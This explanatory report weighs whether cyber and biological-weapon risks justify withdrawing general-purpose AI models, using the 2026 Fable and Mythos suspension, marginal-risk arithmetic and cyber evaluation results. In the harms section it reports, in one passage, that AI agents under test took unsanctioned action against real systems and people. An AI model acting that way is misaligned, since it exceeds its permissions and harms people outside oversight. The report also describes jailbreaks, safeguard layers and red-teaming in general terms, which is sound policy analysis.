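# Biosecurity and cybersecurity as grounds for restricting general-purpose AI models

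## General-purpose models, the products built on them, and two kinds of harm

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build many different products on it. Developers and governments have begun to restrict some of these models because people could misuse them, above all to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Such restrictions may have nothing to do with how well a model performs in the products that rely on it.

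Suppose a hospital uses a note-taking product that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical record. Doctors check the drafts and have found no errors in a year of use. Then the product stops working because the government has ordered the developer of the underlying model to withdraw that model, which it fears could help people break into computers. The company that sells the product has changed nothing, and no medical regulator has complained.

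The hospital is hypothetical, but the arrangement is common. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) describes growing use of such tools, also called AI scribes, in the English health service. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, notes that they commonly run on the same language models as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2026, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). When, if ever, does danger in one field justify taking a model away from users in every other field?

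### From trained weights to the clinic

The chain that ends in the hospital begins with the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, adjusting the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. A second round of training then refines the model. At this stage the developer has almost sole control.

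Language models learn by predicting missing words. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that to fill gaps in arbitrary text, a model has to build an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks nobody trained it to do. Unlike a credit-scoring model, which learns only to score credit, a language model that can summarise a consultation has usually also learned a good deal about software and microbiology.

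A model's weights have to be run on servers before anyone can use the model. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, has a great deal of power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts its own model can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The hospital faced the last of these.

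Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse of a hosted model. The developer trains some of them into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests, and runs others as separate software. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same base model, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an article on the Estonian technology site AM.ee, but Fable adds protective layers that block or redirect sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic reserved Mythos, which lacks those restrictions, for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners. Trusted access means releasing a model or its restricted capabilities only to vetted users.

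The vendor's product sends text to the model through an interface and receives text back. Whoever runs the interface decides which accounts may use it. The interface is also where downstream users first see a restriction. aicentral's *Grounded* reports that in the June episode, requests to the two models were returning errors, with a pointer to an older model, less than five hours after the order arrived.

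Finally, the deployed product is a service for a particular use that runs on a general-purpose model. The scribe's vendor writes the standing instructions, connects the software to patient records and decides what the doctor sees on the screen. The hospital chooses the product and supervises its use. In England, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* helps by pointing to a national registry where suppliers certify themselves and deposit supporting evidence, but procurement and assurance are still done locally.

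*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) observes that one organisation can hold several of these roles, and that some chatbot applications let the user choose among several models. A scribe that supported several models might keep working after losing one, but the vendor would still have to check that the replacement writes safe notes.

Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in the chain can generally see and control only the components it manages itself. A hospital using a product built on a general-purpose model, for example, cannot inspect the model's weights. The model's developer also cannot foresee many of the ways others will use it. Wang and colleagues connect this to a general legal reluctance to hold makers of general tools liable for what other people do with them.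 Telephone makers, for instance, are not liable for crimes that people organise over the phone.

Every system built on a model nevertheless inherits the capabilities the model gained in training, and these are not visible from any single application, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The scribe's clean record is therefore good evidence about the scribe but almost none about whether the underlying model can find security holes in a bank's software.

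Model-wide action is a restriction on the model itself, so it also affects every product and user that depends on that model. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, a report on the June episode, lists customer support, software development and analytics among the work that companies now run on such models. Recalling one faulty scribe would not affect any of that work.

Open-weight models are the one exception to the developer's control at the top of the chain. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run and alter the models, and the developers lose every power in the *MAIAM* list over each downloaded copy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) states that every safeguard it discusses becomes unenforceable after open release, because monitoring, revocation and output screening all assume a deployment that the developer still controls. The developer therefore cannot suddenly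 cut off a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, or a person who misuses one.

### Capability, safeguard, jailbreak, threshold and marginal risk

A capability is a task that a system can perform, together with how well it performs it under given conditions. Examples include drafting an accurate clinic letter and finding flaws in software. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. A model can have a capability that none of its users ever uses, so the evidence comes mostly from tests, which are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between results before release and what a model then does in the world.

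A safeguard limits access to a capability, usually without removing it. One example is a classifier, a small program that checks each request to a model and blocks requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. The model may still be able to answer the blocked requests.

That leaves room for a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of blocked requests, from a narrow one, which might get only a single answer about a single program. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and it relies on several layers of protection plus monitoring to catch what they miss. Anthropic wrote this while disputing a government order, so it had an interest in the standard being less than perfection. Still, Bengio and colleagues similarly report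 that attacks across the field have become harder but some still succeed.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply. For example, a developer might commit to stronger protections for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that possibility. A threshold that applies when a danger cannot be ruled out requires much less evidence than one that applies only when the danger has been demonstrated.

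Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models, tools and public information. A model that repeats a fact from a standard textbook adds almost none. Researchers can estimate marginal risk with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Anthropic objected to the June order largely on grounds of marginal risk, saying that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws. This argument has merit, but each new release adds to what is already available, so a long series of models could each add little risk while the total danger grows considerably.

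### How the harms differ

Sector-specific harm arises from using AI in one field, and that field's regulator can address it. For example, an AI scribe might omit an allergy from a patient's summary. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) stresses that these products not only transcribe but also select what is important enough to include in the summary, and that this selection can influence clinical decisions.

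The fault may lie outside the model. Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines, and a separate service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file over a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone would not have found the problem.

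National-security risk is the risk that a model's capabilities contribute to large-scale harm to the public or the state, in this report through cyberattack or biological weapons. It overlaps with what Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, which they distinguish from malfunction. Ordinary fraud is malicious use but not a national-security risk, and financial regulators and the police deal with it without needing to restrict the model.

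One difference between the two kinds of harm is their usual cause. A doctor who relies on a bad summary is using the scribe as its maker intended, whereas a cyberattack normally needs an attacker. However, Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed cases in which no outside attacker was needed. During capability tests, AI agents, which act with little supervision, took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

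The two kinds of harm also have different victims. The patient with the wrong note has a relationship with the hospital and can complain or sue. People who lose their electricity to a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, and may never learn that it did. The hospital could easily be a victim of such an attack too, since locking its patient records does the same damage whether or not its scribe runs on the model the attacker used.

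A defect in a popular scribe would recur in every hospital that bought it, so sector-specific harm is not necessarily small. But that harm is limited by the product's reach, while an engineered pandemic has no comparable limit and could do far more damage. Wang and colleagues describe two ways AI might contribute to one. It could lower the barrier for people without expertise, or it could help to discover more lethal pathogens. They acknowledge that the probability of such harms is nearly impossible to estimate, because there is little history to go by, and that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues consider the strength of those physical obstacles hard to assess.

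A death from a misdiagnosis is as irreversible as a death from a weapon, but a regulator can remove the source of the misdiagnosis. After the first reports, the vendor corrects or withdraws the product so that it does not harm the next patient. Once someone has released a pathogen, withdrawing the model does not protect the people it could still infect. Cyberattacks fall in between, since victims can restore data and repair software but cannot recover a stolen secret.

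This difference matters a great deal to Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of rules aimed at models. The same model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, each with its own risks, and a rule broad enough to cover them all tends to be shallow. They accept rules on the technology itself only as a last resort, for severe harms where remedies after the fact would come too late.

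### Which authorities can act

The remaining difference is who has the power to intervene. For scribes in Great Britain, it is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), whose *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) sets out when such a product is a medical device. If it is one, the manufacturer must register with the agency, accept a risk classification, keep monitoring the product after sale and report serious incidents, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS* by the law firm Bird & Bird. RCP's objection arose because not every scribe qualifies as a medical device. According to another law firm, Mills & Reeve, the revised NHS guidance emphasises the product's intended purpose and the need for a fresh assessment whenever its functions change.

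Other sector regulators work similarly. A financial supervisor authorises banks and can examine how a lender's software treats applicants. A road-safety agency sets standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can order a recall. Each starts with a product and its purpose. None is well placed to assess whether the model inside that product could help a stranger attack the power grid, and a regulator that found such a risk could do little except restrict the product, even though the danger lies in the model.

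Security bodies start with what a model can do. An AI security institute tests models for dangerous abilities and probes their safeguards, as the UK institute did with Fable 5 before its launch. The US counterpart is CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre called CAISI until autumn 2026. An export-control office decides which goods, software and technology may go abroad or to foreign nationals, and under what licence. A signals-intelligence agency intercepts foreign communications and often helps defend national networks, so it may know what attackers are attempting, though it can rarely publish the evidence.

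The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider of a model, the provider of a system and the organisation that deploys it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this division and argues that some protections work better at the model level, because blocking prohibited content there is more reliable than asking every downstream developer to build an overlapping safeguard.

Elsewhere, the body that can measure a danger is often not the one that can stop it. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They found that duties mostly fall on those who deploy, buy or supply AI applications, and that governments had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings. An export-control office, by contrast, can cut off access to a model within hours, even if it has not tested the model itself.

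## Why a model can be restricted when no product built on it has failed

The case for withdrawing the model beneath the hospital's scribe does not dispute the scribe's clean record. It rests on six premises:

1. The dangerous capability lies in the model, and people can reach it by routes other than the product.
2. The product's safety record is a sample of its ordinary users, not of attackers.
3. The harm an attacker could do is large, falls on outsiders and may be irreversible.
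4. The rules of the product's own sector do not reach the attacker.
5. Access to the model materially helps the attacker.
6. Restricting the model prevents more harm than it causes.

If all six premises are true, a government has good reason to restrict the model even though every product built on it works. The premises about routes, records, outsiders and sector rules explain why the scribe's record does not settle whether to restrict the model. They do not justify a restriction by themselves, since most of them are also true of a public library. The argument depends much more on whether the model adds to what attackers can already do, and on what everyone else would lose under the restriction.

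### The capability and the routes to it

The scribe is only one way to use its model, which other people can reach through the developer's chatbot, a programming account or another vendor's product. Even a restricted release may not keep unauthorised users out. In April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his news digest *AI #165* that unauthorised users from an online forum had got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

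The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that no one can judge danger by looking at a model alone. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email is ordinary text, and the model that drafts it has no access to what is behind the link. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask concerns ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

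Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly deny this, since they do not think that training models to refuse is useless. But the premise is about capability rather than safety. A model's ability to produce an answer is the same wherever it is used, even though the harm the answer does depends on who receives it and why.

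The phishing example is also a stronger argument against safeguards trained into a model than against restricting the model. If a model cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, refusal training will not make it refuse only the fraudster. The remaining options are defences outside the model and control over who may use it. Narayanan and Kapoor choose the outside defences. Someone who doubts that those defences will be ready in time could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about context and still want to control access.

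For some products, though, the danger is absent. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an application that takes a photograph as input and can return only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". This restriction, which the engineer built into the system, prevents anyone from using it to get help with a cyberattack, however capable the model inside might be. A medical product could come close to this level of safety if it accepted only clinical recordings from hospital staff, filled in a fixed form and blocked anything else. A scribe that writes free prose is less restricted, so its vendor would have to test the product's safeguards before claiming that the danger is absent.

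Cutting off a product that passes such a test prevents no misuse through that product. This is a good objection to model-wide action, which stops the harmless product along with the dangerous access. It would defeat the premise only if the developer offered the model solely through that product.

### What a million safe uses show

Suppose the scribe has drafted 1,000,000 notes without a failure. If every use has the same chance p of failing, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

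(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With a million uses, the bound is about 3 failures in a million.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug-safety researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that detecting no cases does not show that a drug is harmless. It advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for the effect, how many patients they followed and for how long.

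A bound on the failure rate applies only to the kind of use that produced it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that, for software, each case must be as likely to occur in testing as in real operation. This distribution of cases is called the operational profile. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention. Its failure rate is probably below about one in a million miles, but only in the same operating domain, so a million miles on dry motorways would be little evidence of its safety on icy mountain roads.

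Attackers use a model very differently from doctors. If none of the million notes was an attempt to get help with a cyberattack, the record includes no relevant trials. The probability of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^0 = 1 for any failure rate p, so the record is compatible with every failure rate from 0% to 100% under adversarial use.

A few attacks in the sample would add little evidence about misuse. If ten of the million uses had been attempts at misuse and all ten had failed, the 95% upper bound on the attackers' success rate would be about 26%. Even that bound would be too low, because it assumes the ten attempts are a random sample of all possible attempts. A real attacker can try again after a refusal, keep whatever works and pass it on to others. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading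 language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%.

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems roughly as aviation authorities certify aircraft software. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a statistical test would then bound the system's true failure rate within that range. Their method treats failures as random accidents and explicitly excludes coordinated attacks from the certificate, so even an excellent certificate for a scribe would not show whether people could misuse it.

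The hospital's log also would not show misuse, because it records errors such as missing allergies and wrong doses. If someone used the software to get help with an attack, it would have done what its user asked, so an ordinary quality log would record the request as a success.

Some products have more informative records. A public chatbot with a huge number of users surely has some attackers, and its developer can monitor accounts and hire red teams, testers who try to make the model misbehave. This provides far better evidence than a hospital could collect. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that red teams can miss serious failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have little incentive to build the strongest hacking tests they can, because they may learn that their model is useful for hacking and that they have no way to prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore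 want outsiders to lead such tests.

### Harm to outsiders, and rules that miss the attacker

A hospital that dislikes its AI scribe can stop paying for it, which gives the vendor a reason to improve. People harmed by a cyberattack usually cannot put that kind of pressure on the model's developer. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the White House science office, argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) that markets and liability law often handle catastrophic risks badly and that such risks often need deliberate regulation. One reason is that a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one adds nothing to the threat of a lawsuit. Ball is not enthusiastic about strict rules, and he also feared that a frightening model would panic politicians into going further than necessary.

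The size of the harm would depend partly on the victims' defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must lie downstream of models. Email filters and browser protections, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. In biology, such defences would screen the people who buy materials and the orders they place. Better defences would reduce the harm without restricting anyone's access to a model.

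This is probably right in the long run, but defences take time to build. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, opposed the June order in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026). He reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 software flaws across 281 open-source projects, and that 97 of them (about 6%) had patches. Most of the flaws could not be used in an attack without further work. Krikorian reasonably concludes that the people who maintain this software need more help, including from the models themselves. Still, for the unpatched flaws, outsiders were relying on defences that did not yet exist.

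Sector rules do little to stop attackers from misusing a model. Wang and colleagues observe that existing frameworks already govern particular uses of general-purpose models, such as hiring, lending and housing. Those frameworks influence people who have a licence, a business or a reputation to lose, so a medicines regulator can't use them to deter an attacker who has no dealings with medical products.

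In principle, criminal law covers that attacker, since it forbids computer intrusion and making biological weapons whatever tools the offender uses. But it relies largely on fear of punishment, which is weak when the attacker is in a country that will not arrest him, and weaker still when he is willing to die. The premise should therefore be that no existing rule is likely to stop the attacker in time. That premise is easier to defend for cyberattacks than for biology. Someone making a biological weapon must obtain materials and equipment, so suppliers have a chance to intervene, whereas someone attacking a computer network may need little more than a computer and a connection. The possibility of irreversible harm, however, is much clearer in biology.

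If sector regulators cannot deal with the attacker, the developer is an obvious party to regulate. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers assess the risks of misuse without waiting for certainty about each end use. Narayanan and Kapoor object to making developers responsible for deployment contexts that they cannot know. These positions are compatible, because a developer can test whether its model finds flaws in software even though it cannot foresee that a scribe will drop an allergy from a note on a particular ward. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) would apply such duties to large developers as companies instead of to particular models.

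### Whether the model adds anything

Everything so far could be true of a model that helped attackers no more than a search engine does. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the June order. The letter called models of the Mythos class quite good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and especially strong at turning them into working attacks, but nowhere near unbeatable. A model can have close rivals and still be better than they are, so "not uniquely good" does not by itself show that the marginal risk was zero.

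Krikorian makes a similar case with test results from the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed it in three, a difference far too small to rank the models. He adds that Chinese companies released comparable models that anyone could download at about the time of the order, though he concedes that none of this proves they were equal to Mythos.

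*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the principle of marginal risk behind these objections, but reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, so claims that marginal risk is high or low often lack the measurements to support them. Comparisons also go out of date, because others can weaken an open-weight model's safeguards through further training after release, and the launch of a rival model can erase a real difference within weeks. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding, but the models they considered are now several generations old.

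To count as material, help must also make an attack more likely to succeed. In a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, described in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), almost one-third of model responses gave meaningful help to someone posing as a person preparing terrorist activity. This is good evidence that safeguards fail fairly often, but it doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same problem with an early OpenAI study of biological threats. They approved of its comparison with the internet, but the study did not test whether a model helps people get a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

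### An invented calculation of harm and cost

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a major attack. Each has a 0.01% chance of success without a certain model and a 0.05% chance with it. Each successful attack causes $10 billion of damage.

Without the model: 1,000 × 0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 billion a year

With the model: 1,000 × 0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 billion a year

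The model therefore adds $4 billion a year in expected harm, even though 99.95% of the attackers it helps still fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 10% to 39%.

Even if a model multiplied every attacker's chances by five, most years would still pass without a successful attack. The probability of a quiet year would be about 61%, compared with about 90% if the model added nothing, so one quiet year should shift anyone's opinion only slightly. This weakens arguments based on the absence of disasters so far, even when they cite the record of the whole model and not just that of a scribe built on it.

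Now suppose an unrestricted rival gives attackers the same help. When the government withdraws the first model, attackers switch to the rival, and their chance of success stays at 0.05%. Expected harm is $5 billion with or without the restriction, so the first model's marginal risk is zero and there is no case for restricting it alone. Restricting both models could still prevent $4 billion of harm, but a government that assesses each model separately might leave both available because neither adds risk while the other is available. If the rival is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, joint restriction is no longer possible.

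The cost to lawful users goes on the other side. If the restriction removes all $4 billion of added harm, it breaks even when it costs lawful users $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day. Spread over 10 million users, that is $400 each. A user who can switch to a slightly older model may lose much less than this, while a hospital that has to return to handwritten notes may lose much more. The general condition for restriction is:

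attackers × rise in success chance × damage × share of added harm prevented > cost to lawful users

If the restriction stopped only a quarter of the added harm, the break-even cost would fall to $1 billion.

Some of those lawful users work to prevent attacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, describes the dilemma that the same tools can help both attackers and defenders. According to Krikorian, the Mozilla Firefox team, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed 271 bugs in a single release. Mowshowitz writes in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that even the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos because of the June order. When defenders lose a useful model, attackers may do better than they did before the model existed. The table uses the same invented figures except for the chance of success under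 restriction.

| What happens under restriction | Chance of success with the model available | Chance of success under restriction | Break-even cost to lawful users, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers lose all the added help | 0.05% | 0.01% | $4 billion |
| Attackers lose the help, but defenders are weaker | 0.05% | 0.03% | $2 billion |
| Attackers switch to an equal rival | 0.05% | 0.05% | $0 |
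| Defenders lose more than attackers do | 0.05% | 0.06% | None: expected harm rises by $1 billion |

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophes, they argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, have neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection applies to the example. If the model raised the chance of success from 0.01% to only 0.014%, the added harm would be $400 million, and a restriction that cost $1 billion would do more harm than good.

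The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how much a model must raise the risk to justify a restriction. A fully effective restriction that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if the model raises each attacker's chance of success by more than 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure a rise that small directly, but officials who support the restriction can at least state that they believe the rise exceeds this threshold, and critics can challenge that belief.

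Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But leaving the model available also exposes people to a risk that some reasonably reject, so the principle does not clearly favour either side. The principle does make secret evidence a poor basis for a long restriction, since people cannot assess a justification they have not heard.

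### Older controls on dual-use goods and pathogens

Governments controlled things for their potential misuse long before AI. Export controls, for example, cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. A precision machine tool that makes engine parts may also be able to make missile parts, so its manufacturer may need a licence to export it, even if it has always worked well in car factories. Rules on dangerous pathogens follow similar reasoning. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it may hold certain listed organisms, including the bacterium that causes anthrax, and the government checks the people who will have access to them. A laboratory with a perfect safety record is not exempt, because that record does not show what someone could do with a stolen sample.

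These precedents support restricting something because it could be misused, even if no accident has happened, but they give much weaker support for switching off a general-purpose model. Few people need anthrax bacteria, and officials can vet them individually without much burden on anyone else. A general-purpose model may have millions of users, most of whom have no interest in microbiology or software flaws. Export licensing also normally applies to a particular item, buyer or destination, so the manufacturer's other customers keep their machines. The closest equivalent for AI would be trusted access, which limits the dangerous capability to vetted users.

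Physical goods are also easier to keep scarce. Krikorian argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, whereas other developers are increasingly reproducing the capabilities of Mythos. He also reports that some experts doubt whether a legal doctrine designed for exported goods fits software that a company provides remotely. He grants that a control can gain time. That time is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, but they can do much less with it if the same order has taken away the tool they were using.

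Exporters can usually consult a published list that describes controlled goods in technical terms. Krikorian complains that in June there was no published threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the order's scope. A government could fix this by publishing a capability threshold in advance, so the complaint is a weaker objection to controlling models than the number of lawful users who depend on them.

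Governments can restrict a hosted AI model after its release more easily than a machine tool after its export. A machine tool is very hard to recover once it has reached a foreign factory, but a model's host can withdraw access today and restore it next week. Restricting a hosted model is therefore fairly reversible, although its users may not recover what they lost in the meantime.

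## Cyber capability as a ground for restriction

The case for restricting a model depends heavily on how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success. In cybersecurity, evaluators can rarely measure this directly, because attackers hide their failures and nobody can run experimental attacks on working hospitals. Evaluators instead test the abilities that an attacker would need.

### What evaluators measure

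Evaluators test whether a model can find software flaws that nobody else has noticed, because an attacker could use them to break into a system. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not know about it and so have had no days to fix it.

Many flaws are useless to an attacker, and even a serious one takes skill to use. An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw. ExploitBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), gives a model known flaws and measures how often it produces exploits for them.

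A real intrusion usually takes many such steps. Someone who breaks into a receptionist's computer may want the patient records on a different machine, and must work through the network to reach them without getting lost or giving up. To test whether a model can do this on its own, evaluators build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which it can attempt a long intrusion.

Defenders use all these skills too. A maintainer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and a working exploit shows which of several hundred reported flaws to fix first. Companies also pay penetration testers to break into their networks. Defenders have to worry about every flaw because an attacker may need only one. A repair does protect against every attacker at once, but only after users install it, and many are slow to do so.

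### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it was a general-purpose model, similar to the company's existing Claude Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic held it back because of its skill in security research. This also prevented companies from using it for work unrelated to security, such as drafting clinical notes.

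Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Anthropic reasoned that other developers, perhaps ones that didn't care much about safety, would soon have similar models, so defenders needed a head start.

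The best-known result came from Mozilla, whose scan with Claude Mythos led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's account, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). This was not a controlled comparison, since the second search may have covered more code or taken more effort. *Mozilla* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a debate at the time over whether Anthropic was exaggerating an ordinary improvement. Mozilla's figures are good evidence that Anthropic was not exaggerating, because Mozilla's own engineers repaired the flaws and a browser maker has little to gain from overstating how many it had.

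According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. This project-wide total calls for more caution because it relies on the partners' own counts. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, reported 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Here, six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic assessed a small number of cases itself.

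| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Reviewers judged real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers judged both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

About 91% of the checked flaws were real, which is impressive given how many worthless AI-generated reports maintainers receive. But only 62% were as serious as the model had claimed. Anthropic applied the 62% rate to all 6,202 flaws and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be high or critical. This assumes that the 28% the reviewers had checked were typical of the rest, so the estimate is too high if they checked the most promising cases first.

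These results show that the model finds many real flaws. They are weaker evidence of how well it would carry out an attack, which takes further steps after finding a flaw.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tested the later stages. The institute first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, which required breaking into a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

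The institute then tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial exploration to full takeover. It estimated that human experts would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. About a month later, a newer version of the model completed both ranges when the institute tested it, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The table also includes the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that Krikorian cited against the June order.

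| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least as large as three completions against six would still occur by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

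Long tasks also magnify small gains in reliability. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p then finishes with probability p^32:

0.963^32 ≈ 0.30

0.984^32 ≈ 0.60

Raising the success rate at each step by about two percentage points is therefore enough to double the completion rate. This is one reason a model can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within a few months, and why regulators who wait for the first completed attack may get little warning.

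An attacker can also try more than once. With a 30% chance of succeeding per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. That holds on the range, where a failed attempt has no consequences, but on a well-run network the first failure might alert the security team, who would block the next four attempts.

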